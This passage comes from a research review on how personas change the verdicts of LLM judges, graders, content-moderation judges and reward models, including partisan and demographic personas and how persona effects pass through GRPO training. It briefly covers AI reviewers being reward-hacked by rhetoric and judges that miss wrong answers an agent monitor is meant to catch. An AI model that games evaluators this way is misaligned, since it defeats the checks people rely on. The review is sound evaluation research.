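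Laddha and colleagues also suggest that longer reasoning lets a persona influence the verdict more, but this held for only some models. With long reasoning, the gap between the best and worst personas widened for Phi-4-mini (from 1.06 to 11.74 points), Phi-4 (0.55 to 1.36) and Qwen3-14B (0.08 to 0.49), but narrowed for Llama (10.49 to 6.15) and Qwen3-4B (1.39 to 0.30).

The effect of reasoning may depend on the persona, which would fit the figures better. The strict persona lists faults to look for, and a judge limited to 10 tokens has no room to look for them. Llama lost 5.4 points under this persona with long reasoning, compared with 0.1 on short verdicts. The lenient persona requires no search, and a judge may be less likely to overlook a mismatch between the two final answers if it writes out the comparison. That would explain why long reasoning reduced Llama's loss under the lenient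 persona from 10.2 points to 2.4. With only five judges, this is little more than a guess. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-marking experiment, ten newer models also had the answer key, and using medium rather than low reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency, but the experiment did not compare personas.

Marking rules in a persona instruction may matter more than the character it describes. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared otherwise identical runs on two computer-science exams, with and without a short "strict grader" preamble. The preamble pushed 14 of 17 matched pairs outside the study's acceptable band of error, and the average error grew by a factor of 1.69 to 7.11. With this preamble, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave the students an average of 0 marks out of 35. Preambles that asked for "rigorous" or "exacting" grading each pushed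 only 2 of 13 models outside the band. Unlike those preambles, the "strict" one also contained two sentences of marking policy.

This helps explain the results in *SLMJURY*, where a strict persona with different wording reduced the same Llama model's performance by only 0.1 points on short verdicts. It also suggests that operators should check personas for rules such as "give partial credit" or "if uncertain, lower the score", and consider whether those rules belong in the marking criteria. The exam study found no clear relation between a model's size and how much a persona worsened its marking either ($\rho = -0.21$, $p = 0.42$). But GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 all stayed within the band under the strict preamble, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error rose only from 1.86 to 2.75 marks.

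### What accuracy and an answer key can hide

Accuracy combines two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Judging by the students' published scores, about 44,300 of the answers were right and 20,500 wrong, so a judge that accepted everything would still be 68% accurate. Laddha and colleagues report that Llama's extra errors under the lenient persona went toward accepting wrong answers, and Phi-4-mini's under the strict persona toward rejecting right ones, but they give no counts. If all the extra errors went in those directions, the share of wrong answers that Llama accepted (its false negative rate) rose by about 32 points, three times its fall in accuracy, and the share of right answers that Phi-4-mini rejected (its false positive rate) rose by about 17 points.

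The mix of right and wrong answers therefore strongly affects how robust a judge appears. Suppose only 1 answer in 100 were wrong, as might be true when a monitor watches a mostly well-behaved agent. The same 32-point rise in Llama's false negative rate would then lower its accuracy by about 0.3 points. Llama would look as stable as Phi-4 in a table like the one above, even though it would miss 32 more of every 100 wrong answers.

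Accuracy could also stay stable while the threshold for accepting an answer shifts. If a strict persona made Qwen3-14B reject 400 more right answers and 400 more wrong ones, its accuracy would not change. Such changes would be unlikely to cancel out under all six personas, so Qwen3-14B's verdicts are probably stable. Separate error rates for right and wrong answers would show whether they are.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, supplies 31% of the answers. On this test Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%, whether their verdicts were short or long. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that HellaSwag demands, but a judge with the answer key only has to check whether the student chose the same option. Three capable models failed at this about a fifth of the time, at almost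 identical rates, so it seems at least as likely that the program misread some of the students' answers. In that case even a perfect judge might score only about 90% overall, and the personas brought Qwen3-4B close to that score.

An answer key probably makes a judge less sensitive to personas, because it fixes what "correct" means and leaves little for a strict or lenient judge to reinterpret. Judges that apply a safety policy have no answer key. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% of the verdicts flipped for a Claude Haiku model, 35% for a Gemini Flash model and 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A new policy is a much stronger intervention than a persona, and a good judge ought to follow it. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that the verdicts of a judge like Qwen3-14B would stay stable under a lenient persona if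 it had to decide for itself what was acceptable.

None of the judges in *SLMJURY* is nearly as capable as a frontier model. The exam results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 suggest that stronger models handle a strict preamble better, but those results come from one task and don't cover lenient personas. Laddha and colleagues call their personas "adversarial", yet all six were in the system message, where normally only an operator can write. The experiment doesn't show whether a student could get the same leniency by addressing the judge in an answer.

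### Whether an expert persona makes a judge better

Operators usually add a persona hoping for better judgments, and a common one is "you are an expert in this field." Most of the relevant evidence is about models that answer questions, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this evidence is mixed. It has some bearing on judging, because knowing more should help a judge too, but an expert persona could improve the style of a model's answers without improving its ability to spot mistakes.

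*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. It covered nine open models and 27 tasks with objectively correct answers, 21,575 questions in all. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Significant gains alone were much less common. Llama-3.1-70B had the most, in 37% of tasks, when another model chose a fairly specific field of expertise for each question. Gemma-2-27B, given very narrow experts, got worse in 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved in. A fixed persona such as "expert in biology", which is closest to what operators write for judges, had a small positive effect on average that could easily be due to chance.

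The same study also tested irrelevant personas that gave only a name or a favourite colour. For some models, the worst of these personas significantly changed accuracy in up to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result from twelve names or six colours, which makes harm more likely to appear by chance. But their regression, which didn't select the worst result, also showed significant losses from irrelevant personas. Larger models weren't more robust to them. Giving a judge a name and a backstory to make it sound authoritative therefore risks making it less accurate, for no obvious benefit.

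*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every version of an expert persona reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy was 71.6% with no persona and 68.0% with the shortest one, which lowered it least. This result probably deserves extra weight, because choosing the right option from a list is closer to judging than writing an answer is. The personas did help with five of eight categories of open-ended task, including reasoning and extracting information. A "safety monitor" persona raised the rate at which models refused attacks by as much as 17.7% on one benchmark. For a monitor, that would be an improvement only if refusals of harmless requests didn't also rise.

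In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions with and without expert roles drawn from a set of 38, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. A generic expert persona raised expertise depth from 3.638 to 3.823 but lowered clarity from 4.896 to 4.716. The average score barely changed (from 4.390 to 4.373), and neither did accuracy (from 4.054 to 4.052). This is weaker evidence than the study of 27 tasks because it used one answering model and one AI judge, which may itself favour professional vocabulary. It still suggests caution about AI judges given expert personas, since their explanations may sound more authoritative while their verdicts are no more accurate.

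### Whether a harsh persona makes a judge better

There is at least some direct evidence on how harsh personas affect judging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton, at the University of Idaho, used GPT-OSS 120B to score four models' explanations for 400 items on nine qualities. The judge gave nearly everything high marks, so Overton added three lines telling it to be a harsh but fair evaluator. Scores fell and spread out more, which Overton takes as a sign that the judge was now picking up differences it had missed.

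A wider spread is useful only if the differences are real, and the trial had no correct scores to check them against. The averages give some reason to doubt the differences. Under the harsh prompt, GPT-OSS's own explanations dropped from second place among the four models to last across the nine qualities. More than half of that decline came from coherence, where their average fell from 4.86 to 3.63, much further than any other model's. Either the harsh prompt exposed a flaw that the original prompt had missed completely, or it made the judge overreact to something in its own style. Overton also thinks the judge may have overreacted, and asks whether the result would hold in a larger sample.

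*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) ran a larger test, using AI reviewers for research papers. Strict instructions lowered the mean score from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower, but the ranking of papers stayed broadly the same (a rank correlation of 0.86). If a conference accepts a fixed number of papers, the lower scores mostly don't change which ones get in. Strictness also did not make reviewers more consistent when only a paper's rhetoric changed.

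*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* reports a more favourable result. Telling judges to decide conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers with persuasive explanations by 25% in relative terms, averaged over ten judges. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 for another. Telling a judge to be cautious can therefore counteract a specific bias towards accepting too much, but an operator would have to test the instruction on the judge in question.

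Defining the faults seems to be a better way to catch them than asking the judge to be severe. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested judge prompts on chains of reasoning with deliberately introduced errors. Adding definitions of omissions, contradictions and invented claims to a generic prompt raised the detection of omissions by 48 points, with no increase in false positives. A further instruction to check for missing premises raised it by another 11 points, but it also raised the false positive rate on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at detecting contradictions and invented claims.

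## Political and demographic personas in content moderation and rating

Content moderation rarely has agreed correct answers, because people disagree about which posts are hateful, and their disagreement partly follows politics and demographics. An operator might therefore give a judge a political or demographic persona to represent some group of raters, or give it one unintentionally by describing a moderator with recognisable politics. Such a persona can change which posts the judge removes while barely changing its accuracy.

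### How equal accuracy can hide opposite errors

Suppose a platform has 100 posts criticising supporters of party A and 100 criticising supporters of party B. In each set, 50 posts are hateful and 50 are acceptable. An operator runs the same judge twice, once as a supporter of A and once as a supporter of B.

| Invented case | Posts about A's supporters | Posts about B's supporters |
|---|---|---|
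| Persona supports A | 5 hateful missed, 15 acceptable flagged | 15 hateful missed, 5 acceptable flagged |
| Persona supports B | 15 hateful missed, 5 acceptable flagged | 5 hateful missed, 15 acceptable flagged |

Both personas make 40 errors (80% accuracy), flag 100 posts, and have overall false negative and false positive rates of 20%. But the persona that supports A removes 60 posts about A's supporters and 40 about B's, and the other persona does the reverse. An audit that reported only the overall figures would miss this difference.

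Within each set of posts, $d'$ is about 1.8 under both personas, so only the threshold differs, and it is lower for posts about the persona's own party. An operator can detect this difference only by calculating error rates separately for each target group.

### Extreme personas from a political compass

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, looked for effects like this in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test under each of 200,000 personas, which were short descriptions of synthetic characters. The test places a respondent on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers then picked 100 extreme personas from each corner of the compass and, for a separate test, 200 from the far economic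 left and 200 from the far economic right.

A persona's political position came from the model's answers, not the persona's description. Some of the selected characters are openly political, such as a socialist who argues that free trade worsens inequality, but the same corner includes a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. The moderation prompt told the judge to reflect the persona's likely values, biases and "sensitivity level to hateful content". Only the persona changed between runs, and the results average over many personas, so rewording is a less likely explanation for differences in verdicts here than in most persona experiments.

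Adding a persona changed average accuracy by no more than 1.3 points in five of the six models tested. Three models classified 10,000 texts, some of them attacks on racial, religious and other identity groups, and three vision models classified 458 memes. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3% with a persona, when it flagged only 3% to 6% of the memes.

The tendency to flag changed more. Libertarian-left personas produced the most flags in five of the six models. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of texts under authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% under libertarian-left ones. The published precision and recall imply false negative rates of about 26% and 17%, respectively, and false positive rates of about 20% and 24%. Accuracy was still a percentage point lower under the libertarian-left personas, because only about 22% of the texts were hateful and the additional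 false positives outnumbered the additional hateful texts caught. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the personas seem to have shifted almost only the threshold for flagging, since the calculated $d'$, a measure of how well the model separates hateful texts from others, is 1.41 and 1.42. In the 70B model it is 1.49 and 1.69, so the personas may have affected that ability as well.

Civelli and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of personas using Cohen's kappa, the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa. On the identity texts, Llama-3.1-70B's kappa was slightly higher for personas from the same corner (0.878) than for personas from different corners (0.840). The gap was larger on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, where kappa was 0.583 for personas with the same politics and 0.414 for personas with opposed politics.

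The table shows the percentage of posts flagged under far-left and far-right personas. All 688 posts were labeled hateful in the dataset, so this is also the percentage of hateful posts caught.

| Target of the post | Llama-3.1-8B (left / right) | Qwen2.5-32B (left / right) | Llama-3.1-70B (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 69.6 / 51.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 / 42.0 | 48.4 / 35.1 | 61.2 / 41.4 |
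| Right-wingers | 56.6 / 42.5 | 44.1 / 50.4 | 63.1 / 75.9 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 61.6 |

The smallest model caught more attacks under left-wing personas, regardless of the target. The two larger models caught more attacks on the persona's own side. Posts about communists, Democrats and Republicans followed the same pattern. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, but three text models from two families are weak evidence for a trend.

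Since the test contained no acceptable posts, it can't show whether a left-wing persona also flags more harmless criticism of the left. The prompt also asked for the persona's biases, so the judges were partly following instructions. The experiment is good evidence that an operator can get partisan verdicts by asking for them, but weaker evidence that a persona that only hints at political views would produce them unintentionally.

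### Why the team's earlier study found so little

Eight months earlier, part of the same team had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) reported no correlation between a persona's position on the political compass and its decisions about hateful memes. They tested 60 personas on one vision model, the 8-billion-parameter IDEFICS-3. On the main collection of memes, agreement between personas, measured by kappa, was 0.863 within a corner of the compass and 0.851 between corners.

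The October study tested the same model and got 0.863 and 0.843, nearly the same as in February, but interpreted the results differently. The number of persona pairs rose from 1,770 in February to 79,800, because the October study used 400 personas, and with 79,800 pairs even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The significance is probably also overstated, because pairs that share a persona aren't independent. For this model, the February conclusion still seems about right.

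The larger effects appeared with larger models, posts chosen for attacking political groups, and a prompt that mentioned biases. The February study had none of these, and its prompt asked only for the persona's perspective. The topic seems to matter a great deal, because Llama-3.1-70B's gap in kappa was over four times as wide on political posts as on identity texts. How much the stronger prompt contributed on its own is unknown.

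The February study hinted at the later findings. When the researchers explicitly labelled 40 personas as left- or right-leaning, kappa on a second, more varied collection was 0.849 among left-wing personas and 0.859 among right-wing ones, but 0.807 between the two sides. Because kappa measures only how much the personas agree, even a clear split wouldn't have shown which posts each side was flagging.

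### Whether partisan personas resemble partisans

A partisan judge might be defensible if it reproduced the views of real people. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans whether they would remove hateful posts about Black, White, Jewish or Palestinian people. Supporters of both parties gave priority to removing posts that attacked Black and Jewish people over posts that attacked White people, and the post author's party made no difference. But Democrats were generally 10 to 20 points more willing to remove posts of any kind. The parties differed mainly in their threshold for removal, which resembles the smallest Llama's behavior. The survey didn't include attacks on political parties, so it can't show whether real partisans protect their own side as the larger models did under partisan personas.

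Partisans can disagree more about other content. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, the probability of wanting a false headline removed was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans.

Political personas probably exaggerate the differences between real partisans. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three models answer US opinion surveys as people with specified demographics and party loyalties. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real respondents. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model tested, exaggerated the most, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more uniform. Telling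 a model that people often hold mixed views reduced the exaggeration, mostly by making each simulated person less consistent from one occasion to the next. The study tested survey answers, not moderation decisions, but an operator who asks a model for a typical Republican's verdict will probably get an exaggerated version of it.

### Demographic personas as stand-ins for raters

Asking a model about a group's point of view can still be reasonable. When raters disagree about whether a comment is offensive, some may know something the others don't, such as that people often use a phrase as an insult. Simply averaging the ratings gives the largest group the most influence. Recruiting enough raters from a small group is slow and expensive, so a model that could predict their ratings would be useful.

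Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, provide some of the best evidence for this idea. They define the quantity to predict as

$$f^*(x, g) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_g}[Y_h(x)],$$

where $Y_h(x)$ is 1 if person $h$ finds comment $x$ toxic and 0 if not, and $P_g$ is the population of group $g$. So $f^*$ is simply the share of the group that finds the comment toxic. For 120 comments, they obtained labels from at least 50 members of each group. One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from real members of the group.

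A model can match the accuracy of four people's averaged labels and still be far off. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, for example, the average of four yes-or-no labels has a standard error of about 24 points. The models' errors grew as groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common groups. Letting models reason sometimes made their estimates worse, because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

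Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of a group would object. A demographic persona instead tells the judge to answer as a member of the group, and this seems to work less well. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested it on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale, with and without a profile such as "woman" or "Black woman". For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities $p$ that the model gave to the five ratings with the distribution $q$ of ratings from real members of the group:

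$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{4}.$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the probability moved times the number of scale points it moves. A perfect match gives $s = 1$. Misplacing 30% of the probability by one point lowers $s$ by 0.075.

The effect depended on the model's training. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, moved closer to the groups' ratings in 10 of 11 cases, and every group benefited on average. For instruction-tuned models, which operators normally use as judges, the average effect was close to zero because the profiles moved judges closer to White raters and men but away from Black raters, Asian raters and women. For these minority profiles, $s$ fell most on offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women, and did not fall on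 politeness.

Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the losses to stereotypes, and their figures for offensiveness support this. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher than the average rater, but the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned judges' scores by 0.080. Women scored comments only 0.003 above the average, but the woman profile raised the judges' scores by 0.039. Larger models matched human ratings better overall but did not respond to profiles any more accurately. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution for a single text may come from one or two people. The averages over thousands of texts are more reliable.

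### Correcting persona ratings with human ones

A biased persona rating may still contain useful information. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a way to combine such ratings with human ones. Suppose an operator wants to know how safe its users would consider a chatbot's answers, on average. It has ratings from crowdworkers, who differ from the users and skip some of the items. It can also generate a persona rating for any combination of rater and answer. The estimate is

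$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat\mu(W_i,\hat Y_i) + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat\alpha_j\left[Y_j-\hat\mu(W_j,\hat Y_j)\right].$$

Here $W$ describes the rater and the content, $\hat Y$ is the persona rating and $Y$ is the human rating. A statistical model $\hat\mu$, fitted to the crowdworkers' ratings, predicts the rating a person would give. The first sum averages its predictions over the $N_t$ cases that resemble real use. The second sum compares the predictions with the human ratings in the crowdworker sample of size $N_s$. The weight $\hat\alpha_j$ is larger for kinds of rater and content that the sample under-represents, and zero where a crowdworker gave no rating.

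In a hypothetical example, the predicted ratings for the users average 2.9 on a four-point scale. After weighting, the crowdworkers' own ratings average 0.3 lower than the ratings predicted for them, so the corrected estimate for the users is 2.6.

The method is "doubly robust" because it can still work when either its predictions or its weights are wrong. If the predictions are right, the differences in the second sum average out to zero, so bad weights do little harm, and if the weights are right, the second sum cancels the bias in the predictions. Formally, the product of the two errors must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N_t}$. A poor persona makes prediction harder but doesn't by itself invalidate the estimate.

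When personas rated how harmful chatbot conversations were on a scale from 1 to 4, the average of their ratings missed the true mean by 0.34, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained it. With the correction, the average error fell to 0.02 and the intervals contained the true mean 86% of the time, still short of 95%. Most of the persona ratings in these tests were human ratings with artificial errors added. When Guerdan and colleagues used personas played by actual models, the ratings correlated with human ones at only 0.23 to 0.43, but the correction still gave better coverage than the best competing method.

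The correction assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations. That assumption would fail if, for example, the operator recorded age and race but politics drove the ratings. The correction also applies to an average over many cases, so it can help an operator evaluate a chatbot but can't help a moderation judge decide whether to remove a particular post.

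### What remains when there is no persona

Removing the persona doesn't make a judge neutral. In the experiment by Occhipinti and colleagues, most models without a profile were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones, and all were closest to college-educated raters. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with demographic groups on three of its datasets and found the models consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. An operator testing a persona therefore can't assume that the verdicts given without one are correct.

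Judges also favour claims that agree with what they learned in training. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Some were single sentences with no evidence. For example, the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1, and the claim that it cannot scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither sentence makes an argument. Across models, the average gap in scores between harmful or false claims and their negations reached 3.4 points.

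Four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to assess rhetoric regardless of agreement, failed to fix the bias for harmful claims and misinformation. Instructions to be independent made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model's explanation described the claim as unsupported, but the model still gave it a high score.

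Training can create this bias even when no facts are involved, so it can't always be defended as a judge using what it knows or recognizing that true claims are more persuasive. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on documents praising a fictional person, and its rating for the bare claim that this person is smart rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were only about 1 to 1.7 points, much smaller than in the most striking examples. A reward model with this bias could pass it on to a model trained on its scores.

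The size of the bias varied widely in other tasks. When essays differed in their conclusion but not in their structure, Gemma-2-9B scored well-written essays with harmful conclusions 3.4 points lower, and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.24 points lower. Some of this bias may be desirable in moderation, since a judge that detects a false medical claim can flag it as dangerous. It is harder to defend when the judge has to apply a neutral rule to a contested political claim.

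Even an answer key helps only if the judge follows it. In a fact-checking task, Zahraei and colleagues found that models often disregarded an authoritative document when it contradicted their training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes similar failures in judges that grade answers to questions, and those failures also persisted under common changes to the prompt.

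## Reward scores, and what training passes on from a judge's persona

When a moderation judge wrongly removes a post, the error affects that post. Errors in a reward model's scores can spread further, because training uses the scores to change another model, which may then repeat the error in many conversations. But a persona can change all of a reward model's scores without changing what the other model learns, because that depends on how the scores for answers to the same prompt compare with each other.

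### Why a constant shift cancels

The reward $r(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a scalar (a single number) with no unit and no natural zero. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked which answer is better. The usual formula for turning two rewards into a probability comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives it as

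$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}},$$

where the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. In the earlier tax-form example, the clear explanation had a reward of 2.1 and the muddled one 0.4, so the formula gives the clear one an 85% chance of winning. Rewards of 102.1 and 100.4 would also give 85%, because only the difference counts.

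Now suppose the reward model's input includes a persona $p$, which could be an instruction about the judge's attitude or a description of the user. The new reward has three parts:

$$r_p(x, y) = r(x, y) + b_p(x) + g_p(x, y).$$

The constant $b_p(x)$ is the average change that the persona causes across the answers to $x$, so it is the same for all of them. The remainder $g_p(x, y)$ differs from answer to answer and averages zero. In the Bradley–Terry formula, $b_p$ multiplies every exponential by the same factor and cancels. The difference between two rewards becomes

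$$r_p(x,y_1) - r_p(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + g_p(x,y_1) - g_p(x,y_2),$$

which contains $g_p$ but not $b_p$.

The same thing happens in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method. The model in training writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software converts each score $r_i$ to an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

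where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that group's scores. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Adding $b_p$ to every score also adds it to $\bar r$, so the subtraction removes it, and $\sigma$ doesn't change. The remainder $g_p$ survives because it moves some answers up or down relative to the group's mean.

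In an invented example, a model writes four explanations of the tax form. A judge with a strict examiner persona scores all four 2 points lower, while a judge with a friendly tutor persona scores only the friendly explanations 2 points higher. The advantages are in brackets.

| Answer | No persona | Strict examiner | Friendly tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, formal | 3 (+1.34) | 1 (+1.34) | 3 (+0.45) |
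| Clear, friendly | 2 (+0.45) | 0 (+0.45) | 4 (+1.34) |
| Muddled, formal | 1 (−0.45) | −1 (−0.45) | 1 (−1.34) |
| Muddled, friendly | 0 (−1.34) | −2 (−1.34) | 2 (−0.45) |

The strict persona has $b_p = -2$ and $g_p = 0$, so training proceeds as it would without a persona. The tutor persona has $b_p = +1$, with $g_p = +1$ for friendly answers and $-1$ for formal ones, so training reinforces the friendly clear answer most and suppresses the formal muddled one most. An audit that compared average scores would wrongly rank the strict persona as having the larger effect on training, because it moves the average by 2 points and the tutor moves it by only 1.

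The cancellation fails if the developer keeps every answer above a fixed score, or scores answers in the same group under different personas. It also fails for pass-or-fail rewards, even if the persona only shifts the threshold. If the pass mark in the example is 2, two answers pass without a persona but none pass under the strict examiner. All four then get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

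### Whether a persona can point a reward model at a group

Elle tested whether a persona could make seven open reward models favour the opinions of a chosen group. In the main test, the reward models scored every answer option for questions from US opinion surveys. Elle turned each question's scores into shares with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for more than two options, and measured alignment by how close these shares were to the answers of real people in the group. Shifting every option's score by the same amount doesn't change the shares here either, so the test measured the part of a persona's effect that training could pick up.

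The personas came in three formats: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about group membership with the answer filled in. None reliably improved alignment, and most models matched a group better with no persona. The differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.086 for the self-description, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the survey question. All three were statistically significant, mostly because there were so many comparisons.

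Elle also tested five of the models on sentences that either repeat or contradict a stereotype. With personas, two models became more likely to prefer the stereotype, one became less likely to, and two barely changed, so an operator couldn't have predicted from the persona alone whether it would help. The results fit those for moderation, where giving instruction-tuned judges a demographic profile did not, on average, bring their judgments closer to those of the group it named. But Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and a current reward model that reasons in words before it scores might follow a persona more closely.

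### Identical answers, different users

A description of the user can change scores more than Elle's personas changed alignment. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 127 questions about opinions and personal dilemmas. Three reward models then scored each answer seven times, once with no information about the user and once with each of six psychological profiles, so any difference between an answer's scores came from the profile.

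Adding a user profile to the prompt raised ArmoRM's scores but lowered DeBERTa's and Skywork's. When the profile described an anxious, distressed user, ArmoRM's scores were 0.76 standard deviations higher than with no profile, while DeBERTa's were 1.08 lower and Skywork's 1.12 lower. When it described a driven, assertive user, ArmoRM's were 0.31 higher, DeBERTa's 1.11 lower and Skywork's 1.02 lower. DeBERTa's and Skywork's scores each fell by nearly the same amount for these two very different users, so much of the drop may come from having any profile in the prompt.

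The experiment doesn't support Harry and colleagues' conclusion that a model trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users and one trained with Skywork would learn to deprioritise them. It used only one answer per question, so there is no way to tell how much of a score change is the same for every answer. If Skywork's scores fall by the same amount for every answer to a distressed user, GRPO removes the whole penalty. Supporting the conclusion would require at least two answers to each question, and a profile that changed the gap between their scores.

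It is also debatable whether the scores should stay the same. Harry and colleagues argue that a good answer should adapt to the user's state of mind, which conflicts with their other principle that the user's state should not affect the score of a given answer. GPT-4o wrote its answers without seeing any profile, so they may well have been worse for someone in distress, and a lower score could be correct. The disagreement between the models is harder to defend, since the same answer can hardly be both better and worse for the same person.

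### Separating the constant from the tailored bonus

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran an experiment that can separate the two parts. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as Black or white, or as female or male. Under the labelling policy, this detail should make no difference to the answer in 1,737 of the 2,582 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions.

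For each of these 1,737 pairs, a small model wrote 16 answers to each version of the prompt. A Skywork reward model scored every answer under both versions. The analysis excluded answers containing racial or gendered words that the researchers would have had to swap, so both scores were for exactly the same text.

Answers that the model had written for the white version scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the Black one. Answers written for the Black version also scored higher under the white prompt, but only by 0.153. If $c$ is a constant preference for the white prompt and $t$ is a bonus for scoring an answer under the prompt it was written for, then

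$$c + t = 0.331, \qquad c - t = 0.153,$$

which gives $c \approx 0.24$ and $t \approx 0.09$. For gender, the differences were 0.379 for answers to the male version and 0.088 for answers to the female one, so $c \approx 0.23$ and $t \approx 0.15$.

The smaller bonus matters more for training than the larger constant. The constant is the higher score the reward model gives identical text when the prompt mentions a white person or a man. It drops out because GRPO never compares an answer to the white prompt with an answer to the Black one. The reward model gives the bonus to answers tailored to a detail that should be irrelevant, so a model can get it by learning to answer the two prompts differently.

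Demir and colleagues then trained the small model with GRPO for 1,000 steps. Its answers became more helpful, but the gap between the groups widened. Three AI judges gave ordinary GRPO the lowest scores on all four qualities: consistent advice, equal assumptions about ability, even tone, and no unprompted comments on race or gender. The gap might have widened somewhat even with a perfectly neutral reward model, because the small model started out unhelpful, and longer, more detailed answers have more room to differ. But other training methods reached similar rewards with smaller gaps, so at least part of the widening was avoidable.

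A simple remedy is to score each answer under both prompts and average the results, but a high score under one prompt can then make up for a low score under the other. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats an answer that gets 5 under both. Averaging over several personas would have the same weakness. In practice, the averaged scores reduced stereotyping but led the model to add whole paragraphs of commentary on demographics.

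The method that worked best compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let $y$ be an answer to prompt $x$, $y'$ an answer to the other version $x'$, and $\tau$ a rule that swaps words such as "he" and "she". Training adds a penalty of

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2,$$

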